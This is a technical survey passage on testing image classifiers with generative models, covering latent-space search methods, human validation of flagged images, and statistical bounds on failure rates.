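Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, start from random Gaussian vectors instead of a real image. Their generator is a GAN that takes the class as an input. In each generation, the algorithm holds small tournaments to choose parents, exchanges segments between them, adds Gaussian noise to some entries, and lets parents and children compete for survival. The better of their two scoring functions was

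f₂ = (1 − gap between the top two probabilities) + (1 − probability of the intended class),

and higher is better. A confident correct answer scores 0 and a confident wrong answer scores 1. An even split between the right class and one wrong class scores 1.5, and an even split between two wrong classes scores 2. The function therefore prefers a hesitant classifier to a confidently mistaken one, which pushes the search towards images that people may also find ambiguous. Their other function, 1 minus the highest probability, gives a confident error the same score as a confident correct answer.

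With f₂, the classifier got 35% of 1.5 million generated digits wrong, and 75% of about four million images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The baseline was a local search that used f₂ with the same number of evaluations and restarted whenever it got stuck. The evolutionary search flagged 28% more digits and 36% more photographs than this baseline. (Nesmachnow and Toutouh give 22% and 27% because they divide the difference by their own method's count.) This fairly compares two guided searches, but it does not show how either compares with random sampling. Every run starts from a random population, whose failure rate would have provided that comparison without extra evaluations.

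The counts include every image from every generation, and the children of a successful parent may look much like it. Nesmachnow and Toutouh say people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no procedure for checking millions of them.

### Truncation and code mixing

Merabishvili and colleagues did have people check the flagged images, and their counts changed considerably as a result. Their style-based GANs first convert z into an intermediate vector w, which controls the coarse and fine layers of the generator separately. Truncation pulls w towards its average value w̄:

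w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ lowered from 1 to 0.5.

The truncation-only method uses the classifier only to decide when to stop lowering ψ, so it moves in the same direction for every classifier. In one case, the classifier gave the intended answer for a digit that people could not accept as valid, then misclassified it once truncation had made it legible.

Code mixing uses the classifier's scores to choose a search direction. It finds the classes that the classifier scores highest after the intended one, blends part of w with the corresponding part of a vector for one of those classes, and uses binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the classifier's output. Each run ended after 25 such changes. The table gives the share of starting vectors that led to an image that people accepted as valid and the classifier misclassified.

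| Images | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, ψ adjusted per image | Mixing, best fixed ψ | Truncation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.2% | 9.3% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 5.1% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

The abstract's claim that code mixing detects more faults than random truncation holds for the best mixing setting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clothing images, however, truncation alone did twice as well as any form of mixing. The best mixing setting also differs between datasets, and a tester would not know it in advance.

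These are rates per starting vector, and mixing uses many more queries per vector. Truncation generates one image per value of ψ, while mixing may run a binary search for each rival class. Neither method has a random-sampling baseline. The truncation-only algorithm also skips any starting vector whose untruncated image the classifier already gets wrong, and random sampling would have found those errors.

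The human check matters most on MNIST. Without truncation, the two assessors accepted only 11 of the 25 digits that mixing had flagged, so an unchecked error count would have been more than twice the checked one. With truncation at ψ = 0.6, they accepted 20.

### Spreading tests evenly

Some methods ignore the classifier altogether and try to avoid the gaps and clusters that random draws leave. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) composed road scenes from a few settings, such as the position of a car and the brightness of the picture, and chose the settings by low-discrepancy sampling. The discrepancy of n points in a unit cube is

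the largest value, over all boxes B in the cube, of |(share of the points in B) − (volume of B)|,

so a low value means that every box gets close to its fair share.

The toy classifier that errs only between 2 and 2.1 shows the benefit of even spacing. That interval holds 0.49% of the Gaussian's probability, so 300 random draws miss it 23% of the time. If we space 300 points at equal steps of probability, each step is 0.33%, so at least one point must land in the interval. When the interval is much narrower than the spacing, evenly spaced points are about as likely to miss it as random ones.

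Spacing samples evenly through the latent space becomes impossible as the latent vector gets longer. Cutting each of nine entries into 20 intervals makes 512 billion cells. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) instead covers combinations of a few entries at a time. It gives each interval equal probability and chooses latent vectors so that, for any three entries, every combination of their intervals appears at least once. Three entries have 8,000 combinations, so at least 8,000 vectors are needed. For MNIST the algorithm used about 14,700.

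This guarantees a hit on an error region only if the region depends on at most three entries and fills a whole combination of intervals. The search can miss an error that requires a particular combination of slant, thickness, loop size and position.

Dola and colleagues also target rare images, which they define as those whose latent vectors are unusually long or short. They count a fault whenever two networks trained on the same data disagree. If the image has one right class, at least one of the networks must be wrong, but the count misses cases where both make the same error. On MNIST, the networks disagreed on 5.2% of tests from the central 99% of the distribution and on 19.6% of tests from a rare region holding about 0.01% of it. Rare images are therefore worth testing, but they measured realism only for the central region, so some of the extra disagreements may be over malformed digits.

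The CIT4DNN paper reports better coverage than random sampling for rare images, with a million times fewer inputs. Much of that saving probably comes from the choice of baseline. Ordinary random draws land in the rarest region about once in 10,000 attempts, but a tester can sample that region directly. The length and direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, so the tester can pick a random direction and scale it to a rare length. Sampling this way would be a much stronger baseline.

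*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) correctly objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses. CIT4DNN still flagged more images than a search guided by the classifier.

### Moving towards other classes

The evidence for that is in Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. They introduced a method called LATTE and compared it with SINVAD and CIT4DNN at 10,000 images each. LATTE encodes a real image as a latent vector z and an image of another class, the anchor, as a vector a. It then moves three tenths of the way from one to the other,

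z′ = z + 0.3(a − z),

replaces each part of z′ with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook learned in training, and decodes the result. Each test takes one query. LATTE never uses the classifier's scores to choose a direction, so it isn't guided search in the usual sense. The labels of the anchor images do the guiding.

The table shows how often two classifiers disagreed. SVHN is a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs.

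| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE does best in every comparison, and CIT4DNN, which ignores the classifier, beats SINVAD by a factor of about three or four. Using the classifier's output evidently does not guarantee more flagged images. This may be partly because SINVAD's genetic algorithm searches for the closest change of output rather than for as many changes as possible. Each method also came with its own generator, so Duan and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of whole pipelines.

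In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues used one classifier at a time and counted every image whose output differed from that of the real image it came from. With a digit classifier that is 99% accurate on the test set, LATTE changed the output for about 30% of its images. A high rate is to be expected because LATTE blends each digit with a different one, and some of the blends may have no clear class. Duan and colleagues call these changes signs of instability, not definitive errors. They also used a pretrained vision network to measure how far the images had drifted from the originals, and found less drift for LATTE than for its competitors, but this does not establish what digit a person would see.

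Here too, a random baseline is missing. Moving the same distance in a random direction would show how much the anchors contribute, and sampling from the whole latent space would give the ordinary failure rate. The absolute counts are also uncertain. For one digit classifier, the main comparison gives 2,875 changed outputs, but a separate experiment on step size gives more than 4,300 at the same setting.

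### What a guided search cannot estimate

A result such as "76% of generated traffic signs failed" mostly reflects the search rather than how bad the classifier is. When Speth and colleagues raised the clipping limit from 0.25 to 1, the flagged share rose from about 49% to 91%, although the classifier, the decoder and the failure probability stayed the same.

Switching from random sampling to guided search changes the ranking of classifiers less than it changes the size of the difference between them. Random sampling flagged 4.5 times as many images on the plain traffic-sign network as on the spatial transformer. With gradient search the ratio was only 1.7, because a search that already succeeds most of the time can't succeed much more often on a worse classifier.

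Deliberately sampling rare images distorts the rate in the same way. In Dola and colleagues' MNIST tests, the rarest region had nearly four times the disagreement rate of the central region, but it adds only about 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate because the generator rarely draws from it.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence too. In the single-classifier experiment by Duan and colleagues, SINVAD found a change of output for only 32 of 100 starting digits on one network, despite 10,000 attempts at each. LATTE found one for all 100. SINVAD had therefore missed changes that existed for the other 68 digits, but without LATTE's results, nobody could have known whether the search had failed or the classifier was robust for those digits.

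A random sample with no failures is more informative than a guided search of the same size that finds none, because the random sample puts an upper limit on the failure probability. Reweighting can sometimes recover that probability from biased draws, but it requires knowing how likely the search was to choose each vector, which none of these guided searches calculates.

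## Human checks on whether the flagged images are real errors

Nearly all the failure rates above count flagged images. An image is flagged when the classifier's output differs from the intended label, but either could be wrong, so researchers have asked people to look at the images and decide. In the two largest studies, people confirmed between 4% and 100% of a method's flagged images as real errors, depending on the dataset and on how the method alters images.

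### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check the order. Many other systems have no simple oracle, and testers can only check an output by redoing the system's work themselves. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) calls this the oracle problem. The problem is acute in image classification, because a program that reliably gave the true class of any image would itself be a perfect classifier.

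A test set avoids the problem because people have labelled its images in advance. A generated image has only an intended label, and the generator may have failed to draw what it was asked for. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish two kinds of failure. One is an invalid image, which people can't confidently assign to any of the task's classes. A classifier doesn't reject such images the way a square-root function can reject a negative number, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. Validity also differs from realism, since an edited photograph of a dog may look fake and still plainly show a dog.

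The other failure is a valid image of the wrong class, such as a 5 that a search has turned into a clear 6. The table lists the possible cases when the intended label is 5.

| People see | Classifier's output | Flagged? | Is the classifier wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | no | no |
| 5 | 6 | yes | yes (a counterexample) |
| 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| 6 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 5 | no | yes |
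| no clear digit | any | sometimes | no right answer exists |

### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran five tools that alter an image until a classifier's output changes. DeepXplore covers patches of the image or changes its brightness. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels. SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, searches a latent space for the nearest point where the output changes. Feature Perturbations alters the values inside a generator's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points, so it could not handle photographs.

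Each tool produced 100 flagged images intended as MNIST 5s, 100 intended as 5s from SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 20 intended as pizzas from ImageNet. In total, 220 people took part through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image was not a digit. For pizzas, they chose "pizza", the classifier's output, another real object or no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped images if the two people disagreed about validity.

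In the table, "valid" is a share of the images on which both people agreed, and "kept label" is a share of the valid ones. The last column is the product of the other three and approximates the share of all the tool's images that were counterexamples.

| Dataset | Tool | Agreed | Valid | Kept label | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
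| MNIST | SINVAD | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
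| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 50% | 60% | 83% | 25% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SINVAD's results show that validity alone is a poor check, because a valid image may no longer show the original digit. On MNIST, every SINVAD image on which people agreed was a recognisable digit, but 42% of these images were no longer 5s. On SVHN, people accepted 67 of its images as house numbers, but only about six of those still showed a 5.

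Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. That fits the results on SVHN and ImageNet but not MNIST, where slightly fewer images from Feature Perturbations than from SINVAD kept their labels. A simpler explanation for MNIST is that both tools stop when the classifier's output changes, and a good classifier changes its output at roughly the point where the digit itself changes.

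DLFuzz has the best record overall, but that is because it barely alters the images. It can't find errors on 5s written in a style missing from the starting images, and finding such errors is the main reason to use a generative model.

The SVHN figures probably make all the tools look worse than they are. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet people said half of its valid house numbers no longer showed a 5. These pictures are small and blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may misread many unaltered ones too. Riccio and Tonella report no control group of unaltered house numbers, which would have shown whether they do. Even so, people answering the same question accepted far fewer of SINVAD's images as 5s.

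The study covers one class per dataset. A 5 needs only a small change to become a 3 or a 6, so results for other digits could be quite different. The ImageNet results are also imprecise because there were only 20 images per tool. SINVAD's 60% validity is based on only the ten images on which people agreed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. Offering "pizza" as one of four answers may also have raised label preservation.

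### Automated validators

Riccio and Tonella ran the same images through SelfOracle and DAIV, two programs that try to detect invalid images. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data. An autoencoder usually reconstructs an image less accurately when it is unlike the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is invalid.

The programs differ in how they set the threshold. SelfOracle fits a Gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and Riccio and Tonella set its threshold so that it would reject only 0.01% of such images. DAIV also requires a set of images from outside the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

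The validators agreed with people less often than a program that accepted every image would have, although Riccio and Tonella call the average agreement of 78% a good match. People accepted 819 of the 914 images on which they agreed with each other, so such a program would have matched them on 90% of images. DAIV matched them on 70% and SelfOracle on 81%. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, all of them house numbers.

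On MNIST, DAIV rejected 59 DLFuzz digits that people could read. DLFuzz had added faint noise to the backgrounds, which are completely black in the training data. On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. An autoencoder trained on a thousand kinds of photograph learns to rebuild edges, textures and patches of colour. An incoherent patchwork contains these too, so the autoencoder rebuilds it well even though people see no object in it. DAIV's outside set didn't help, because it consisted of celebrity portraits, which are also photographs. The autoencoder rebuilt many of them about as well as ImageNet pictures, so no threshold could separate the two.

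Neither validator checks the label. A 5 that has turned into a perfect 1 passes, and should pass, because it is a valid digit.

Merabishvili and colleagues screen images before showing them to people, and one condition is that the classifier under test gives the intended answer with high confidence. This condition removes some malformed images, but it can also remove legible ones that the classifier gets wrong, which are what a tester wants to find.

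More recent validators use some human labels or a stronger judge. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image similarity and has people label selected images as it learns. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% higher than that of the methods it was compared with. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that take both images and text, uses a vision-language model as a judge. The judge compares each altered input with the original and its known answer, then classifies the expected answer as preserved or changed, marks the input as invalid, or abstains. It does this without access to the tested model's output, so that output can't influence the expected answer. In a separate step, the judge is given the output and decides whether it is correct. This method addresses label changes, but the judge is itself a vision model and may make mistakes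 on the same images as the model under test. Its verdicts therefore need to be checked against human judgments, especially on flagged images.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models compared

The tools Riccio and Tonella tested differ in both search method and generative model, so their results can't show which of the two causes the bad images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same genetic algorithm on a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. They started from 100 latent vectors per model, discarded those whose images the classifier already got wrong, and searched from the rest until the classifier's output changed. Two people again judged each flagged image, and 364 people took part in total. The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation sizes.

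| Task | Model | Flagged | Valid | Valid and kept label | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | Autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
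| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Autoencoder | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Across all the rows, people confirmed 363 of the 1,104 flagged images (33%) as real errors. The diffusion model gave the most confirmed errors on photographs and the fewest on digits. Maryam and colleagues had fine-tuned it for each task from Stable Diffusion, which was built for colour pictures. The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet come from very few images, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears.

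Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations harm validity or label preservation. With the smaller mutations, people confirmed 271 of 715 flagged images, or 38%, so the overall difference is modest. It was large in one case, the diffusion model on SVHN, where confirmed errors fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95.

Maryam and colleagues set the diffusion model's guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the text prompt naming the class, to 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search. The weaker guidance could change what an image shows even before the search has moved far, so some images may no longer have matched their labels. Comparing the starting images at both settings would show how often this happens.

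### Smaller studies

The low rates in both large studies come from searches that stop as soon as the output changes. Some methods deliberately produce ambiguous images. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two classes until the classifier finds both about equally likely. About 20 people per dataset ticked every class they could see in ten images from each method. For Mimicry's MNIST images, the original digit scored 46% and the target digit scored 42%. These images are useful for studying where a classifier's boundaries lie, but counting them as errors would be a mistake.

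The same people gave SINVAD a label-preservation score of 36% on MNIST and 13% on SVHN. Riccio and Tonella reported 58% and 9%. The two studies used different questions and search goals, but in both, SINVAD preserved labels far less often on SVHN's house numbers than on MNIST's handwritten digits.

A method can preserve more labels by penalising changes to the image. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, steer a diffusion model towards a wrong output while keeping the pixels close to those of the starting image. On ImageNet classes, people judged that 79% of the resulting images kept their label, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based method. The survey had only 20 usable responses, and the GIFTbench figure is based on four images. Agreement between people was fairly low, at 0.34 on a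 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey named the class and asked whether it was present, which probably produces more favourable answers than asking people what they see.

The figures are far higher when people judge generated images in general, not only flagged ones. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes details such as colour or weather by rewriting an image's caption and generating a new picture with the same layout. People judged that more than 99.7% of its ImageNet pictures kept their label. The share among flagged pictures could be much lower. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class 0.3% of the time, and the classifier correctly recognises what those images show. Its answers then differ from the intended labels, so all of those images are flagged. If the classifier also errs on 1% of the other images, the wrong-class images make up 23% of the flagged ones.

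### What people saw in the early experiments

In a pilot study of images from their latent-space search, Zhao and colleagues altered 20 MNIST digits, once to mislead a random forest and once to mislead LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. People judged the images that misled the random forest to be handwritten 88% of the time, and those that misled LeNet 71% of the time. Comparing the two versions of a digit, they chose the one that misled the random forest as closer to the original 87% of the time. When they compared the LeNet images with ones made by a standard pixel attack, they found the latent-space changes more natural 78% of the time.

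These answers support the claim that the more accurate classifier needs larger changes. They are weak evidence of whether the images are errors, because a 3 that has become a tidy 8 still looks handwritten.

The ratings discussed so far all concern guided searches or altered images. For digits drawn from random noise, the best evidence is a small experiment by Fijalkow and Gupta. They showed 100 generated digits to five people, who named each digit and rated its quality. People correctly identified 96. Of these 96, all five people called 63 near-perfect, another 26 had at least one rating of "perturbed but clearly identifiable", and at least one person found 8 hard to identify. The remaining four digits were "rubbish" or looked like the wrong digit. The three groups of correctly identified digits add up to 97, not 96, so one of the numbers must be off by one.

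Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier should be "0.96-correct" to match human perception. But they define the δ in "δ-correct" as the permitted failure rate, so they must mean 0.04-correct.

If the 100 digits were a random sample, four failures put the generator's error rate between about 1.1% and 9.9%, with 95% confidence. Fijalkow and Gupta's small classifier disagreed with the simple GAN's intended label on 1.11% of images. At these rates, the classifier would flag 111 of 10,000 images, and people would fail to identify between about 110 and 990 as intended. These bad images could account for all of the flagged images or none of them. Fijalkow and Gupta suggest studying the misclassified images but give no human ratings of them, so we can't tell how many of the 111 are the classifier's fault. They also don't say which of their GANs generated the 100 digits.

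Their eight classifiers each agreed with the simple GAN between 97.84% and 99.64% of the time, more often than people did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers recognize digits better than people. A classifier must output one of ten classes, and a malformed image from a generator of 8s may still resemble the training 8s enough to be classified as an 8.

### Correcting a failure rate with an audit

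An audit can turn a raw failure rate into an estimate of the classifier's real error rate. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 digits at random and the classifier disagrees with the intended label on 300 of them, a raw failure rate of 3%. People then examine 100 of the flagged images, chosen at random:

- 40 show the intended digit, so the classifier is wrong.
- 30 show another digit, which the classifier named correctly.
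- 5 show another digit, and the classifier named a third one, so it is wrong again.
- 25 show no clear digit.

The classifier is wrong on 45% of the audited images, which implies about 135 real errors among the 300 flagged images. That is about 1.4% of the 10,000 images, less than half the raw rate.

That figure is too low, because it assumes that the classifier is right about all the other 9,700 images. If the generator draws a 3 when asked for an 8 and the classifier outputs "8", nobody flags the image because the two agree. This can easily happen when both networks learn from the same data. If a few 3s in the training set are labeled "8", the generator may learn to draw similar 3s when asked for an 8, and the classifier may learn to call them 8s.

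So people also examine 200 unflagged images. They find two that show a different digit from the one the classifier named, and four that show no clear digit. Two in 200 is 1%, or about 97 hidden errors among the 9,700. Leaving out the invalid images, for which there is no right answer, the corrected rate is

(F·e + U·h) / (F·v + U·w),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged images, e and h are the shares of each group that the classifier got wrong, and v and w are the shares that are valid. Here that gives

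(300 × 0.45 + 9,700 × 0.01) / (300 × 0.75 + 9,700 × 0.98) = 232 / 9,731 ≈ 2.4%.

The hidden errors raise the estimate by about a percentage point and account for most of its uncertainty. Finding two errors in 200 audited unflagged images is consistent with a true share of 0.12% to 3.6%, or between 12 and about 350 hidden errors. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from 1.5% to 4.9%. Each error found among the audited unflagged images stands for about 49 images, compared with three for each error found among the flagged ones. A tester who wants a better estimate should therefore mainly audit more unflagged images, while one who only wants counterexamples can ignore them. Checking δ-correctness would take a separate audit for each of the ten digits.

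Unflagged images seem to matter in practice, judging by Fijalkow and Gupta's numbers. If 4% of the simple GAN's digits are bad, then 400 in every 10,000 are bad, but the small classifier flagged only 111 images of any kind. It must therefore have given the intended label to at least 289 bad images. Some of those would be illegible, and others would be hidden errors because they show a different digit.

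After a guided search, an audit can count the counterexamples among the flagged images, but it still can't give the failure probability.

Auditors should not see the intended label or the classifier's output, since either could sway them on an unclear image. They should see flagged images mixed with unflagged ones and some real test images. If they misread 5% of real house numbers, they probably misjudge a similar share of the generated ones.

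## What a finite random sample can prove

Suppose an audit has removed every wrong label, and the generator's distribution is the one the tester cares about, ignoring differences between generated and real images. Each random draw then either passes, meaning the classifier outputs the intended label, or reveals a real error. A random sample can put an upper limit on the failure probability. Even under these favourable assumptions, no number of passes proves that the classifier is always correct, although one failure disproves it.

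### Why passes cannot prove universal correctness

If C(G_c(z)) differs from c for a single z in the region R, universal correctness on R is false. It doesn't matter how the tester found z, so for this purpose a guided search is as good as random sampling. Anyone can confirm the result by running the same latent vector through G_c and C again.

Passing every query doesn't prove that a classifier has no errors unless the search has tried every possible image. The toy classifier that errs only between 2 and 2.001 passes 10,000 random draws 58% of the time. The problem is general. Suppose a search has run a classifier C on n images from G_8, and C labelled all of them "8". If G_8 can make more than n different images from R, there is an image x* = G_8(z*), with z* in R, that the search never tried. Define C′ to output "3" on x* and to agree with C on every other image. C′ passes the same n queries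 but is wrong at z*, so we can't tell from the n results which of the two classifiers we have. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because C and C′ give the same answers and so lead to the same queries.

One might object that a classifier with one wrong image is contrived, and that its failure probability may be zero. But an ordinary neural network can have the same defect on a region of positive probability. Take C′ to be C with

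b(x) = max(0, h − M · ‖x − x*‖₁)

added to its score for "3", where ‖x − x*‖₁ is the sum of the pixel differences. We choose h large enough for "3" to win at x*, and M large enough for b to be zero on all n images already tried. For a 784-pixel image, this takes 1,569 extra ReLU units, the standard component that outputs max(0, t). If the generator and the original scores are continuous, C′ errs on a whole neighbourhood of z*, which random sampling has some chance of hitting. The argument doesn't exclude a proof that uses the network's weights, since those differ between C and C′.

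Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the number of possible latent vectors is finite, but with 64 entries of 32 bits each there are about 10^616, far too many to test. Exhaustive checks are feasible only for much smaller input spaces. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports an exhaustive check of a small network that counts symbols in short sequences. The network failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, and in all 42 some symbol appeared six or seven times. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would have missed all 42 failures about 29% of the time.

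### What a smoothness bound would add

The spike in C′ is steep, so knowing that the composed network is smooth would rule it out. Let m(z) be the score of the intended class minus the highest other score, so that the classifier is right wherever m(z) is positive. Suppose we know a number L such that

|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′ in R,

where the distance is the largest difference in any one entry. A single draw with m(z) > L · r then proves that the classifier is right everywhere within r of z.

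With a one-number latent vector, this makes universal correctness easy to prove. Every value between −3 and 3 is within 0.5 of one of the six points −2.5, −1.5, and so on up to 2.5, so checking that the margin exceeds L/2 at those points is enough. With 64 entries, the same spacing requires 6^64 points, or about 6 × 10^49, which would take 2 × 10^33 years to check at a billion images per second. Two points per axis would still take over 500 years, and each margin would have to exceed 1.5L.

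Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. If the classifier is smooth, it must also be wrong throughout a box of some minimum size around each confident error. But even at the centre of a 64-entry latent space, where the Gaussian is densest, a box that extends 0.5 in each direction has a probability of about 2 × 10^−27, so any feasible random sample would almost certainly miss it.

L is also hard to find. The product of the layers' largest stretch factors is an upper limit on how fast any single score can change. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change up to twice as fast. Doubling the product therefore gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. Eight layers that can each double a distance give L = 512, and the margins on the six-point grid would then have to exceed 256. Zhao describes a weaker property, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which requires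 the bound to hold only for most random pairs of nearby inputs. Sampling can test for this property, but the spike could be among the exceptions.

### Estimating the failure probability

Estimating the failure probability p is much easier. If k of n independent draws fail, the estimate is k/n. Each draw counts as 1 if it fails, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of n such draws, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula doesn't depend on the number of latent entries or the size of the network, which is why sampling remains practical where a grid does not.

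Fijalkow and Gupta say that 10,000 samples give a precision of 0.01. This is correct as a 95% margin of error in the worst case, a failure probability of 0.5, where the standard error is 0.005. The margin is smaller for smaller failure probabilities. If the 1.11% failure rate of their small network on the simple GAN came from 10,000 samples, its margin is about 0.002.

The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on an approximation that breaks down when failures are few. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p and every n:

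P(|k/n − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

To derive it, apply Markov's inequality to exp(s(k − np)) for some s > 0. Each draw contributes a factor of at most exp(s²/8), so the chance of overestimating by t or more is at most exp(−snt + ns²/8). The best choice, s = 4t, gives exp(−2nt²), and underestimates double it. Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/α) / (2t²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n is about 18,400. The normal approximation gives 9,604, but only as an approximation.

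Hoeffding's inequality is useful for planning a sample, but the interval it gives for the results is needlessly wide because it ignores how rare failures are. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. The table compares the three 95% intervals for 10,000 draws.

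| Failures | Normal approximation | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.36% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | −0.010% to 0.030% | 0% to 1.37% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.038% to 0.162% | 0% to 1.46% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| 111 | 0.90% to 1.32% | 0% to 2.47% | 0.91% to 1.34% |

With no failures, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the classifier never fails. With 111 failures, in the last row, it gives nearly the same interval as the exact method. That sample neither confirms nor refutes a failure probability of at most 1%. If the true probability is 1.11%, even 35,000 draws would give only about a 50% chance of refuting that bound.

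These intervals assume that the tester fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps drawing until the interval looks good enough will tend to stop at a lucky moment. A sampling experiment in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* shows a simple remedy: draw until the interval is narrow enough, throw the sample away, and draw a fresh one of the same size. (The main method in that paper computes bounds that hold with certainty, for a narrower set of latent vectors.)

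### When nothing fails

If the failure probability is p, the chance that n draws all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α gives an upper limit of

1 − α^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. At 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3/n, so after 10,000 passes the failure probability is at most 0.0003. If it were higher, a run of 10,000 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. The table gives 0.00037 because it uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends.

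A failure probability of 0.0003 still means about 300 errors per million images on average. If the classifier fails only in a region with probability one in a million, 10,000 random draws will miss that region about 99% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes about three million draws.

Showing that p is below 0.01 takes only 299 draws if none of them fails, but this test rejects many good classifiers. One with a true failure probability of 0.005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299. A test that uses a larger sample and allows a few failures would accept such a classifier more often.

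δ-correctness requires every class to meet the limit, so a digit classifier needs ten samples. Suppose each digit passes 10,000 draws. If a tester states a separate limit for each digit, there are ten chances to be wrong, and keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing each limit only 0.5%. The limit for each digit is then 0.00053 instead of 0.0003. With 10,000 draws in total, or 1,000 per digit, it is 0.0053.

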